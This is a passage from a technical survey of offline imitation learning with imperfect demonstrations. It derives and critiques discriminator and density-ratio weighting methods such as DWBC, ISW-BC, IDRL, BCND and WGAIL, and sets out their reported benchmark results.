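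In the main test of four MuJoCo tasks, the pool combined 40 expert trajectories with a million random steps. The true share was just under 4%, a fifth of the assumed share, yet varying η made little difference to the results. This is because the first stage only has to put the trajectories in roughly the right order, and a wrong η mostly changes the scale of their scores. The method still relies on an assumption about the share through the 80% cut-off. If more than a fifth of the pool is good, some good trajectories necessarily end up among the safe negatives. One of the test pools was 25% good, and TAILO still did slightly better than its competitors there. Lowering the cut-off to 30% reduced performance.

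Yan and colleagues also compared TAILO with DWBC and found TAILO better in both settings they tried, even though DWBC also had the expert's actions. They then swapped parts of TAILO for their counterparts in ORIL. Computing BC weights from the scores, instead of running reinforcement learning on them, made the largest difference. The type of positive-unlabelled training made the smallest, but removing positive-unlabelled learning altogether sharply reduced performance in some settings. Removing the constraint that keeps the discriminator smooth made the scores of expert trajectories extremely high and the policy significantly worse, which fits the point that the corrected loss alone does not stop memorisation.

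### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work tries to give the discriminator more information. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) criticises DWBC and similar methods for measuring only how similar a state is to the expert's. Its method uses a simplified model of the environment to search the pool for useful behaviour that starts from states other than the expert's. TAILO's sum over later states serves a similar purpose, but only along recorded trajectories.

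*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds a set of demonstrations known to be undesirable, providing the negative examples that positive-unlabelled learning has to infer. In tests that varied the number of expert trajectories in the pool, the method performed well on 7 of 8 tasks, with lower-quality pools than its competitors needed. The earlier method ReCOIL learned 4 of the 8 as the pools improved. The additional labels take little effort where failures, such as a dropped object, are easy to recognise.

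Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, find that a discriminator trained on a few expert state-action pairs and a million others learns slowly and unreliably, especially at first. To address this imbalance, they estimate how common each pair is in each set by fitting a simple statistical model to the states and a cloned policy to the actions. They then penalise the discriminator for departing from the ratio these estimates imply, and weaken the penalty as training goes on.

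They tested the policies with random noise added to the observed states. Without noise, the pool brought no benefit. On Hopper, the weighted policy scored 94.5 and BC on expert data scored 95.0. At the highest noise level, the scores were 62.2 and 10.5, and the gaps on the other three tasks were at least 33 points. A pool that covered many states, even with data from random policies, was more useful than one with only near-expert data. Bad demonstrations can therefore help in states the expert never reached, which is an argument for keeping some weight on them, as DWBC does. But the comparison includes no other way of weighting a pool, so the gains can't be credited to the new penalty.

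## When discriminator weights collapse: importance weighting and its limits

A slight change to the formula for DWBC's pool weight, 1/(1 − d), makes the weight a density ratio, with no need to assume what share of the data is good. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, Li, Xu and colleagues use this ratio in ISW-BC (importance-sampling-weighted behavioural cloning), the strongest competitor to ILMAR in Fan and colleagues' tests. Li and Xu's paper, the later version of *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), shows that if the classifier fits its training data perfectly, the weights can make the pool useless.

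### From a classifier to a density ratio

ISW-BC merges the expert set and the pool into a union, then trains a classifier c(s,a) to output 1 on the expert set and 0 on the union:

L(c) = E_expert[−log c(s,a)] + E_union[−log(1 − c(s,a))]

Take one pair, with frequency p_E under the expert and p_U in the union. It contributes −p_E · log c − p_U · log(1 − c) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives p_E/c = p_U/(1 − c), and therefore

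w(s,a) = c/(1 − c) = p_E(s,a)/p_U(s,a)

In the one-state example, the expert always picks A, and A makes up 44% of the data. The classifier's best output for A is 1/(1 + 0.44) = 0.694, which gives A a weight of 0.694/0.306 = 2.27, the same as the r/α from Bayes' rule. B gets a weight of zero. The classifier estimates the whole ratio, so the method doesn't need α as an input. The policy then trains on the union with these weights, leaving out pairs whose weight is below a threshold δ.

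DemoDICE, an earlier method, reaches its weights by a detour. It looks for an occupancy measure ρ that is close to the expert's and also to the union's:

minimise over ρ: KL(ρ, expert) + λ · KL(ρ, union)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. ρ must satisfy the balance of visits that CAIL's weights do not account for. The weight of a pair is its frequency under the solution divided by its frequency in the union. Li and colleagues object that the second term biases the weights, so the method may not recover the expert's policy even with unlimited data.

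The objection is weaker than it looks, because the paper's own theory assumes an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. The first divergence is then infinite for any behaviour that includes an action the expert never takes, so the expert's occupancy measure is the only candidate, whatever λ is. The bias can arise only if the expert's actions in a given state vary or the classifier makes mistakes. Real classifiers do make mistakes, so the bias may still matter in practice.

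### Which bad samples hurt

To judge whether weighting is worth the trouble, we need to know what happens without it. Li and colleagues measure the imitation gap, the expert's expected return minus the learner's. They assume a finite number of states |S|, trajectories of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For BC on N_E expert trajectories, the gap is at most a constant times

|S| · H² / N_E

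In a state missing from the expert set, the policy's action is a guess. The chance of meeting such a state at a given step is at most of the order of |S|/N_E. This can happen at any of the H steps, and one wrong guess can lose the reward from all remaining steps, which gives the factor of H².

For BC on the union, with N_S further trajectories from the pool, the bound is of the order of

N_S/(N_E + N_S) · (V_expert − V_pool) + |S| · H² · log(N_E + N_S)/(N_E + N_S)

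where V is the average return. The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first depends only on proportions. If 90% of the trajectories come from a pool with half the expert's return, the first term stays at 45% of the expert's return, however many trajectories there are. It reflects that BC on the union learns to imitate the mixture.

The paper also proves that a loss of this size is unavoidable in the worst case. In its example, the expert always takes an action worth 1, the pool's policy always takes another worth 0, and the state never changes. With 10% expert data, the learner has a 10% chance of picking the expert's action at each step, as in the earlier one-state example.

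Not every bad sample does this damage. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* distinguishes wrong actions in states the expert visits from samples in states the expert never reaches. If the policy stores a separate choice for each state, only the wrong actions in expert states can spoil a decision that BC would have got right. For example, if a recorded robot takes a wrong turn at the second step and spends the next 998 steps in a room the expert never enters, only the wrong turn does harm. The later steps may even help a learner that strays into the room, since some guidance there can be better than none.

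This distinction is less sharp for a neural network because similar states share parameters. The bounds also provide little information about the size of the gap in real tasks. No gap can exceed H, so the expert bound is informative only when N_E is larger than roughly |S| · H. Tests with one expert trajectory and continuous states are far from meeting this condition.

### Collapse to the expert set

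Now suppose that the classifier, too, can choose its output for each state-action pair separately. It then reaches the minimum of its loss on the recorded data, and with δ = 0 the rest follows in four steps:

1. For each pair, c/(1 − c) equals the pair's observed frequency in the expert set divided by its observed frequency in the union.
2. A pair that occurs only in the pool has an observed frequency of zero in the expert set, so its weight is zero. This holds for good pairs as well as bad ones.
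3. For a pair that does occur in the expert set, the policy's loss counts its frequency in the union times its weight. The frequency in the union cancels, leaving the frequency in the expert set.
4. The weighted loss is therefore exactly the BC loss on the expert set.

The derivation of the density ratio is correct, but it applies to true frequencies, and the classifier has only the observed ones. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish a good pair that the expert happened not to record from a pair that no expert would ever produce, even if the pool contains a million good demonstrations.

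Positive-unlabelled learning does not prevent this, because its loss for a pair that occurs only in the pool is also smallest when the discriminator outputs zero. DWBC puts a lower limit on the output, but that would only give every such pair the same small weight. A flexible network that memorises its training set behaves like the classifier in the proof.

### Smoothness, and what it guarantees

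Making the classifier treat similar pairs alike avoids this collapse, because a good pair in the pool then scores higher for resembling the expert set. Li and colleagues analyse a classifier whose score is a linear function of fixed features, θ · φ(s,a), with fewer features than state-action pairs. They assume that some parameter θ̄ scores all good pairs, including those in the pool, above zero and all bad pairs below it.

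Training does not aim at θ̄, because it labels the good pairs in the pool 0. The proof limits how far this mislabelling can pull the classifier away. Define the margin as the lowest score of a good pair minus the highest score of a bad one. Moving the parameters by a small distance can change the margin only slightly, by at most that distance times F, where F is the distance between the features of those two pairs. The training loss also curves upwards around its minimum θ*, at a rate of at least τ. If θ̄ has a loss close to the minimum, it must therefore lie close to θ*. The trained classifier still separates good pairs from bad ones if

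√(2 · (L(θ̄) − L(θ*))/τ) < margin(θ̄)/F

Some threshold δ then keeps all the good pairs and drops all the bad ones, and the imitation gap is at most of the order of

|S| · H² / (N_E + N_S/κ)

where κ is the largest factor by which the expert visits one of its own pairs more often than the pool's policy does. With κ = 10, a thousand pool trajectories count as a hundred expert trajectories, and the term that made plain BC on the union fail is gone. Because κ is a worst case over all pairs, a single neglected pair can make it enormous. Yoon and Seo object that real pools rarely cover the expert's behaviour as fully as the theory requires.

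The paper acknowledges two further gaps in the theorem. The theorem gives no method for finding features that satisfy the inequality, and it requires the right δ, which nobody knows in advance. All the experiments use neural networks and set δ to zero, so they test a version that the guarantee does not cover, in which bad pairs keep small weights.

A common way to make a neural network classifier smooth is to add a gradient penalty to its loss, which discourages steep changes in its output. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* examines the penalty's use in this setting. The weight c/(1 − c) equals e^g, where g is the classifier's raw score, so if g can change by at most k per unit of distance, the weights of two pairs a distance x apart differ by a factor of at most e^(k·x). Yan and colleagues' ablation of TAILO supports the need for such a constraint.

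But too much smoothness is also harmful. If two pairs share a state and differ slightly in the action, and k · x is 0.1, the better one can get at most 11% more weight. Smoothness has to link good pairs to each other without linking them to bad ones, and whether it can depends on how the inputs describe the task.

Even an exact ratio gives no weight to good behaviour that differs from the expert's. For this reason, *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) argues that resemblance to a few expert demonstrations is too narrow a test of good behaviour.

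### Collapse to uniform weights

A classifier that has learned nothing outputs 0.5 everywhere. All weights are then 1, and ISW-BC becomes BC on the union of the datasets. This can happen early in training, when the gradient penalty is too strong, or when the inputs leave out whatever distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

A small example shows both collapses. Suppose a task has 100 equally common states, each with a right and a wrong action. The expert set has ten samples, one in each of ten states. The pool has nine samples in every state, three right and six wrong. If a state has no weighted samples, the policy chooses either action with equal probability.

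| Weights | Chance of the right action, averaged over states | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| True density ratio: right 2.94, wrong 0 | 100% | 310 |
| Every pair treated separately | 55% | 40 |
| Uniform | 34% | 910 |
| Imperfect classifier: right 2, wrong 0.5 | 67% | 609 |

In the second row, the policy is correct in the ten states in the expert set and guesses in the other 90. BC on the expert set alone would give the same policy. The effective sample size of 40 overstates what the data contribute, because it counts 30 pool samples that repeat the expert's ten.

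Uniform weights do worse than that here, even though they have the largest effective sample size in the table. With six right and three wrong pool samples in each state, they would do better, at 67%. Which collapse does more harm depends on the quality of the pool. An effective sample size close to the size of the expert set or of the union is a reason to inspect the weights, but not proof of failure, since a pool of purely expert data should have uniform weights.

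### A clean pool and a corrupted one

Li and colleagues tested ISW-BC on four simulated bodies, each with a single expert trajectory and one of two pools. The "full replay" pool holds a million samples saved while an agent learned the task by reinforcement learning. The agent learned quickly, so most of the pool is close to expert quality. The "noisy expert" pool has ten clean expert trajectories and five in which random actions replace the recorded ones. Those five pair expert states with wrong actions, which is harmful according to the theory.

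They repeated the comparison on five Atari games, with about 50,000 expert frames and 200,000 in the pool. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Method | Bodies, full replay | Bodies, noisy expert | Atari, full replay | Atari, noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC on the expert set | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| BC on the union | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
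| DemoDICE | 94 | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 7 | 16 |
| ISW-BC | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 |

ISW-BC is the only method that does well in all four columns. With the full-replay pools, it gains almost nothing over BC on the union, which shows that the weights do no harm when the pool is good. DWBC scores 44 in the first column, much closer to BC on the expert set than to BC on the union. Fan and colleagues saw the same weakness with good pools in their tests.

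The averages for the noisy pools combine very different results across tasks. On HalfCheetah, BC on the union reached a return of 5,561, compared with 931 for BC on the expert set, even though about a third of the trajectories in the pool had random actions. On Hopper, training on the union instead of the expert set cut BC's return from 2,468 to 558. One plausible reason is that Hopper falls over when its actions are slightly off and HalfCheetah does not. ISW-BC beat BC on the expert set on all four tasks, though only narrowly on Hopper, where DWBC did best with 3,317 against ISW-BC's 2,624. DWBC also slightly outperformed ISW-BC on Ant.

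A third test uses image classification, which involves no environment. Images are sorted into ten categories, with one style, such as clip art or sketches, as the expert data and the other five styles as the pool. Averaged over the six choices of expert style, accuracy was 84.1% for BC on the expert data, 83.6% for BC on the union, 84.8% for DWBC and 85.2% for ISW-BC. The order agrees with the theory, but the differences are small, and when quick drawings were the expert style, ISW-BC was slightly less accurate than BC on the expert data alone.

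### Clipping, and the price of a cap

The weight c/(1 − c) rises steeply as the classifier's output c approaches 1. An output of 0.9 gives a weight of 9, and 0.99 gives 99, so a small error in the classifier can make one sample count as much as hundreds of others. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a cap C with C.

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, work out what this costs. Their method, Weighted BC (which the paper also abbreviates DWBC), gives each trajectory one weight. A small verified set trains the classifier but not the policy, and the weights are clipped to between 0.001 and 2. They bound the difference between the weighted loss and the loss on clean data. As shares of the largest possible loss, the main parts of the bound are:

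- a sampling error, proportional to C/√N for N trajectories;
- a classifier error, (1 + C)² times the average error of the classifier's output;
- a clipping error, the average amount by which clipping changes the true weights.

Another term accounts for the policy's flexibility and also grows with C. The square comes from the slope of c/(1 − c), which is (1 + C)² where the weight reaches C.

Raising the cap reduces the clipping error but increases all the other errors. If a share α of the trajectories is clean, the true weight never exceeds 1/α, so a cap of 1/α or more doesn't clip any true weights. The next table shows what a cap that high requires.

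| Cap C | Smallest clean share with nothing cut off | Classifier error at which the bound becomes empty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |

The paper describes its guarantee as independent of the contamination rate, but this is true only if the cap C rises as the clean share of the data falls, and a larger C increases the other error terms. The experiments use a cap of 2, so the guarantee covers only data that are at least half clean.

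The bound is also stricter than BC needs. Suppose 10% of the trajectories are clean and the classifier is perfect. The true weights are 10 for clean trajectories and 0 for the rest, and clipping changes them to 2 and 0.001. The clipping error is then about 0.8, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Yet the clean trajectories still hold 99.6% of the total weight, because most of the error is only a change of scale. Clipping does harm when it gives good and bad behaviour the same weight, for example when classifier errors push both above the cap.

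Pandian and Baheri corrupted between 20% and 100% of the trajectories on four simulated bodies by altering actions, states, rewards or the order of later states. Weighted BC kept over 80% of its clean performance up to 60% contamination. Plain BC lost about 0.8% of its performance for each 1% of data corrupted, so it kept roughly half at 60% contamination. With little contamination, weighted BC sometimes performed 3–7% worse than the best baseline.

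The results at 100% contamination are puzzling. On HalfCheetah with corrupted actions, Weighted BC is reported to stay above 10,000 while plain BC falls to about 2,500. At that level there are no clean trajectories to favour, and the policy does not train on the verified set. If every corrupted trajectory gets about the same low weight, the method should behave much like plain BC. Neither the theorem nor the weighting rule explains the difference, so this result is poor evidence for density ratios. The tests also compare Weighted BC only with plain BC and two offline reinforcement-learning methods, not with ISW-BC or the earlier DWBC.

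### When the pool is a hundred times larger

Expert sets are usually far smaller than pools. If a classifier trains on all samples thrown together, this imbalance changes its output. With β pool samples for every expert sample, Yoon and Seo show that the best output is

c = p_E/(p_E + β · p_S)

where p_S is the pair's frequency in the pool. With 10,000 expert pairs and a million others, β is 100. A pair that is twice as common under the expert should get an output of 0.67, but gets 0.02.

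The imbalance alone matters little for the weights. The odds c/(1 − c) are now p_E/(β · p_S), so with β at 100 every weight is a hundred times too small, but a common factor does not affect BC. The imbalance does harm when combined with clipping. Yoon and Seo keep the classifier's output between 0.01 and 0.99 for stability. With β at 100 and no correction, every pair that is no more common under the expert than in the pool would be clipped to 0.01. Among these pairs, those the expert uses regularly would weigh the same as those the expert never produces, so the weights would partially collapse to uniform. Averaging the loss over each set separately, as ISW-BC does, removes β from the formula.

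Separate averaging cannot make up for having few expert pairs, but the penalty for departing from separately estimated frequencies may help. When the penalty's strength is zero, the classifier is the ordinary one. As the strength grows, the output approaches the estimated ratio, whether that estimate is right or wrong. The strength starts at 1 and is still about 0.07 after a million training steps.

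Li and colleagues had trained a classifier precisely to avoid such estimates, because frequencies in spaces with many dimensions are hard to estimate one dataset at a time. The penalty brings that difficulty back in exchange for a steadier start. In a direct comparison without noise and with 10,000 expert pairs, the exchange paid off:

| Task | ISW-BC | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
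| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

These gains of three to six points were observed on four tasks. The accompanying proof shows only that a strong penalty leads to the correct ratio if the frequency estimates are correct. Yoon and Seo add that the pool must cover states outside the expert's data fairly evenly, which rules out tasks confined to a narrow set of states.

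### Correcting the ratio when there are rewards but no expert

Density ratios also appear in offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include rewards and there may be no expert set. One family of methods, called dual reinforcement learning, searches for an occupancy measure that gives a high reward while staying close to that of the data. These methods then use the ratio of the first measure to the second as the weight in BC.

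Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, first tested how good such weights could be. They gave a classifier an additional expert dataset, computed c/(1 − c) and ran weighted BC on the original recordings. On average, this beat leading offline reinforcement-learning methods in each of three task groups (locomotion, mazes and kitchen chores). The comparison is deliberately unfair because the other methods had no expert data, but it shows that BC learns well with a good ratio.

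Existing dual methods fell short of it, and the paper proves one reason. The ratio of two occupancy measures is a product:

w(s,a) = [how much more often the good policy visits s] · [how much more often it then picks a]

These methods learn only the second factor because a common training shortcut treats part of the learning target as fixed. That factor averages 1 over the recorded actions in every state, even states a good policy would never enter, so steps inside a dead end keep as much weight on average as steps on the right path. This would not matter if the policy stored each state separately, but a neural network also applies what it learns in the dead end to similar states elsewhere.

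The correction, IDRL (iterative dual reinforcement learning), first learns the factor for actions and then solves for the factor for states, using the requirement that visits to each state must balance. It deletes every step with a weight of zero and repeats the procedure on what is left. The ablation gives these average scores:

| Version | Moving bodies | Mazes | Kitchen chores |
|---|---|---|---|
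| Full method | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round only | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Repeated filtering with the action factor alone | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |

Filtering repeatedly with the wrong ratio performed worse than filtering once with the right one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to fragmented trajectories. When filtering removes a step from the middle of a recording, the method has to estimate the value of what followed, and its estimate tends to be too high.

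They also prove that the average return of the remaining data never falls from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee the same for the policy. Their bound on the policy's return has the same form as the one for ISW-BC, with a penalty that grows as the data shrinks, so each round trades quantity for quality and can discard too much data. One or two rounds worked best on the standard datasets, while the tests that mixed a few expert steps into mostly random data used three.

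## No labels: weighting by the learner's own predictions

Many datasets have no scores, rankings, rewards or trusted examples. A method must then find the good demonstrations from the recordings alone, which is possible only if good and bad behaviour differ in some recognisable way. Most methods assume that good demonstrators agree with one another more than bad ones do. If so, a policy trained on all the demonstrations assigns higher probability to good actions than to bad ones, and these probabilities can be used as weights.

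### BCND: the previous policy as the weight

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, built the simplest method of this kind, BCND. Ordinary BC trains the first policy. Each demonstrated pair then gets a weight equal to the probability that this policy gives the demonstrated action:

w(s,a) = π_old(a|s)

Each round trains a new policy with the current weights, then uses that policy's predictions to compute the weights for the next round. Some fine-tuning methods for language models use the same rule.

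In each round, BCND splits the data into K parts, trains one policy on each part and averages the policies' probabilities. The paper uses five policies and five rounds, with the first round unweighted. In any round, four of the five policies that determine a sample's weight have not trained on that sample, which should make it harder for a bad sample to get a high weight through memorisation.

### What the update does in one state

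Let p(a) be the share of action a among the samples in a state. The weighted policy picks each action in proportion to its total weight, so

π_new(a) = p(a) · π_old(a) / (sum over all actions b of p(b) · π_old(b))

Each round multiplies the data distribution p by the previous policy. The first policy equals p, the second is proportional to p², and the fifth to p⁵. The table shows the share of the right action over five rounds.

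| Samples in the state | Round 1 (plain BC) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action 60%, one wrong action 40% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Right action 44%, one wrong action 56% | 44% | 38% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| Right action 30%, ten wrong actions 7% each | 30% | 65% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Right action 30%, one wrong action 70% | 30% | 16% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

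When the share is 44%, as in the earlier one-state example, BCND does worse than plain BC from the second round on. With more rounds, the probability of the most common action approaches 100%, whether or not that action is right. The collapse reinforces itself because each policy's bias carries into the next set of weights and no outside information corrects it.

The right action makes up 30% of the actions in both of the last two rows. BCND recovers it almost completely when the mistakes are spread over ten actions, but nearly eliminates it when all the mistakes are the same action. The right action therefore has to be the most common one in its state, but it doesn't need a majority.

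Continuous actions change this condition, because the weight is then a probability density, and a small, tight cluster of actions can have a high density. Suppose 60% of the actions are right and vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while 40% are wrong and all exactly 1. If BCND fits a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) policy in each round, the mean action moves from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.72, 0.84 and 0.93, towards the wrong action. If the right actions were all exactly 0, the mean would move from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.01, towards the right action. Sasaki and Yamashina acknowledge that BCND fits the wrong behaviour if bad actions are too frequent or too sharply concentrated.

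The weights also reduce the effective sample size when all the data is good. Suppose the dataset contains only clean recordings of one expert, whose actions vary slightly around a mean, following a Gaussian distribution. Each round favours the actions closest to the mean. In this idealised case, for a body with eight action dimensions, such as Ant, the effective sample size in the fifth round is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of the dataset, which is about 840 out of 50,000 pairs.

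### The assumptions and the bound

The paper's theory describes a demonstrator who is usually right. At each step, the demonstrator follows the optimal policy with probability 1 − ε and some worse policy with a small probability ε. The theory also assumes that rewards are at least zero once the demonstrator has strayed, and that the expected reward per step never rises during an episode. Under these assumptions, a learner π that trains on the demonstrations satisfies

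J(π) ≥ (1/T) · [1 + (1 − e) + (1 − e)² + … + (1 − e)^(T−1)] · J_demo(π)

J(π) is the learner's expected return over T steps, and J_demo(π) is what its actions would earn in the states that the demonstrations visit. The learner takes a non-optimal action with probability e, which is ε plus any error that training adds. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the factor in front of J_demo is 0.63 if e is 0.001 and 0.01 if e is 0.1.

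Sasaki and Yamashina take this as the reason BC fails on noisy data, but the return can be large even when its lower bound is small. The bound also applies to any learner with the same e, so it doesn't prove that BCND's weights help.

The paper justifies the weights by analogy with mean shift, an algorithm that moves an estimate step by step towards the densest part of the data. It also cites a "mode seeking" property of the forward KL divergence, which BC minimises, but that divergence is better known for the opposite effect, spreading a policy over all the data. Repeatedly multiplying by the old policy is enough to explain why BCND concentrates the policy.

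### BCND's own experiments

Sasaki and Yamashina trained an expert on each of four MuJoCo tasks and replaced its actions with bad ones at noise levels ε from 0 to 0.5. The bad actions were uniformly random, noisy versions of the expert's, or always zero. BCND performed much better than a single BC policy on every task. At ε = 0.3 with random actions, more data brought BCND up to the expert's level but had little effect on an ensemble of five BC policies. The constant zero action gave the worst results, as we would expect when mistakes are tightly clustered.

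An ablation with 50,000 pairs separates the effect of the weights from the effect of using several policies. The scores are averaged over the four bodies and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| One policy, no weights (BC) | 0.20 |
| Five policies, no weights | 0.44 |
| One policy, weights from one old policy | 0.37 |
| One policy, weights from five old policies | 0.65 |
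| Five policies, weights from five old policies | 0.75 |

Using five policies without weights helped more than using weights from a single policy, and the full method needs both the five policies and the weights. Its average combines results that matched the expert on Ant and HalfCheetah with scores of 0.57 on Hopper and 0.36 on Walker2d.

A further test on three bodies combined noise levels from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 10,000 pairs at each level, so on average 52.5% of the actions were random. BCND still matched the expert, scoring 1.06 on Ant, 1.09 on HalfCheetah and 1.00 on Hopper. This resembles the case of ten different mistakes, because the random actions are scattered while the expert's actions cluster together.

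2IWIL also reached the expert's level, but it had confidence labels and trial runs. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper says only demonstrations with ε = 0 had a confidence of 1, yet the noise levels it lists for this test don't include ε = 0.

### Independent tests of BCND

Xu and colleagues ran BCND on the 36 datasets they used for DWBC, most of which contain far more poor data than good. On a scale where an expert scores 100, BCND scored between 2.2 and 2.4 on all six Hopper datasets, 2.2 on all six HalfCheetah datasets, and about zero on Walker2d and the simulated hand. On the graded mixtures it averaged 8.5, compared with 43 for BC on all data, so the weights made the results much worse than plain copying. Xu and colleagues attribute this to most of the data being low-quality. Training took 7 hours and 52 minutes, nine times as long as BC.

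Such uniform scores on very different datasets suggest that BCND settled on the same useless behaviour each time, though a problem with this particular implementation could also explain them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had better results with BCND in another independent test, reported in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*. They combined a few optimal demonstrations with many worse ones, which came either from an expert with Gaussian noise added to its actions or from partly trained policies. BCND had a higher average return than BC on 16 of 24 datasets, possibly because partly trained policies still act partly at random. Favouring their most common actions removes some of this randomness, which can help even if BCND never identifies the better demonstrator.

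BCND sometimes collapsed here too. On Walker2d with the mildest noise, its return was 192, compared with 815 for BC. When trained on ten recordings of people steering a robot arm to move a nut towards a peg, BC succeeded in 76% of trials and BCND in 56%. Real operators make different mistakes from a noise generator, which may explain this gap, but it could also be due to having only ten recordings.

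### WGAIL: a weight from the discriminator and the policy

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, bring self-weighting to adversarial imitation. Their method, WGAIL, computes a weight for each demonstrated pair from two things that GAIL already trains, the discriminator D and the learner's policy π_L. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let π be the combined policy of all the demonstrators, and let the advantage A(s,a) measure how much better an action is than what π earns on average in that state. The best policy that stays close to π is proportional to π(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from π. The ideal weight is therefore w = exp(A/β).
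2. If the learner and the weighted demonstrations visit the same states, the best discriminator is D = π_L/(π_L + w · π).
3. Both A and π are unknown, so the paper assumes that A = log π. Since A also equals β · log w, this gives π = w^β.
4. Substituting this into the discriminator and solving for w gives the formula:

w(s,a) = [(1/D(s,a) − 1) · π_L(a|s)]^(1/(β+1))

In GAIL's convention, a low discriminator output D indicates a demonstration, so a state-action pair gets a high weight if the discriminator classifies it as demonstrated and the learner is already likely to choose the action. All weights start at 1, and the method then alternates between updating the weights and training with them. The weight updates stop early because the formula requires a nearly optimal discriminator, and discriminators are usually furthest ahead of the policy early in training.

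The argument depends most on the third step, which sets A = log π and so treats an action as better the more often the demonstrators take it. The paper takes this relation from AIRL, where it describes an optimal expert, but the demonstrators here are assumed to be suboptimal.

The assumption also makes WGAIL similar to BCND. If A = log π, the ideal weight exp(A/β) is π^(1/β), and the learner's target is proportional to π^(1 + 1/β). With β = 1, the target is proportional to π², the same as in BCND's second round. A right action with 60% of the data then rises to 69%, and one with 44% falls to 38%. Unlike BCND, WGAIL does not keep multiplying, and β limits how far the weights can concentrate, whether on right actions or wrong ones.

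Wang and colleagues tested WGAIL on an equal mix of data from partly trained and optimal policies. The table shows how far each body travelled.

| Task | GAIL | 2IWIL | WGAIL | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 114 | 130 | 182 | 178 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 86 | 190 | 196 |
| Walker2d | 10.8 | 11.7 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Hopper | 11.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

WGAIL beat GAIL on every task. Its lead over 2IWIL is weaker evidence of an advantage, because 2IWIL received each policy's normalised return as a confidence score instead of a probability. When the data contained no optimal demonstrations, WGAIL still beat GAIL on three of the four tasks.

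On Ant, the simpler weight 1/D scored 156, so the discriminator alone provided about 60% of the improvement over GAIL. But with the worse data, 1/D scored 83 and GAIL 85.

The researchers also varied the share of optimal data on Ant. WGAIL clearly outperformed GAIL at 25% and 50%, but both methods failed at 12.5% and below. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu et al., 2025) lists the need for a high proportion of optimal demonstrations as WGAIL's main weakness, though the Ant results suggest that they need not be a majority. When three policies of rising quality each supplied a third of the Ant data, their average weights rose with quality, from 0.007 to 0.141 to 0.587. A finished policy probably acts more consistently than one early in training, which would explain its higher weight.

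Results on five Atari games were weaker. The paper reports only minor improvements over GAIL on four of them. On Pong, WGAIL scored −6.0, close to GAIL's −6.7 and far below 2IWIL's 9.9. *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) uses a related method that gives each demonstration a binary weight instead of a graded one, selecting good demonstrations and abandoning bad ones as training proceeds.

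### Symmetric losses and co-training

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2021) changes the classifier's loss instead of weighting the data. Its method, RIL-Co, uses a symmetric loss, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals the same constant c for every classifier output g. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^g) is symmetric, but the logistic loss is not.

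To see why symmetry helps, suppose that a share ε of the labels is wrong at random. The expected loss on an example is then

(1 − ε) · ℓ(g) + ε · ℓ(−g) = ε · c + (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(g)

This is the loss with correct labels, scaled by 1 − 2ε and shifted by a constant, so the same classifier minimizes both when ε is below one half. Above one half, 1 − 2ε is negative and minimizing the loss pushes the classifier toward the wrong labels, which is why most of the data must be good. Bad demonstrations are not random label errors, though, because a poor demonstrator may repeat particular actions, and the errors then do not cancel in this way.

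RIL-Co uses co-training, hence the "Co" in its name. It splits the data in two and trains two classifiers, each of which labels suspected bad samples for the other. This makes it harder for a classifier to reinforce its own mistakes. BCND uses policies trained on other parts of the data for a similar reason. The classifiers' output serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, so RIL-Co needs trial runs. Tangkaratt and colleagues found it more robust than existing methods on continuous-control tasks.

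Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Good Better Best*, later tested RIL-Co on their own datasets. RIL-Co failed to learn the expert's policy on HalfCheetah, where experts supplied less than half of the samples. On Humanoid, where experts supplied more than half, it reached the expert's level, but its performance varied widely. Yuan and colleagues suspect that RIL-Co's two classifiers sometimes mislead each other.

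### Self-motivated imitation

Yuan and colleagues' method, SMILE, drops a demonstration once the learner is at least as good as the person or policy that produced it. It assumes that a poor policy is a good one with random noise added to its actions, so the amount of noise separating two policies measures the gap in skill between them.

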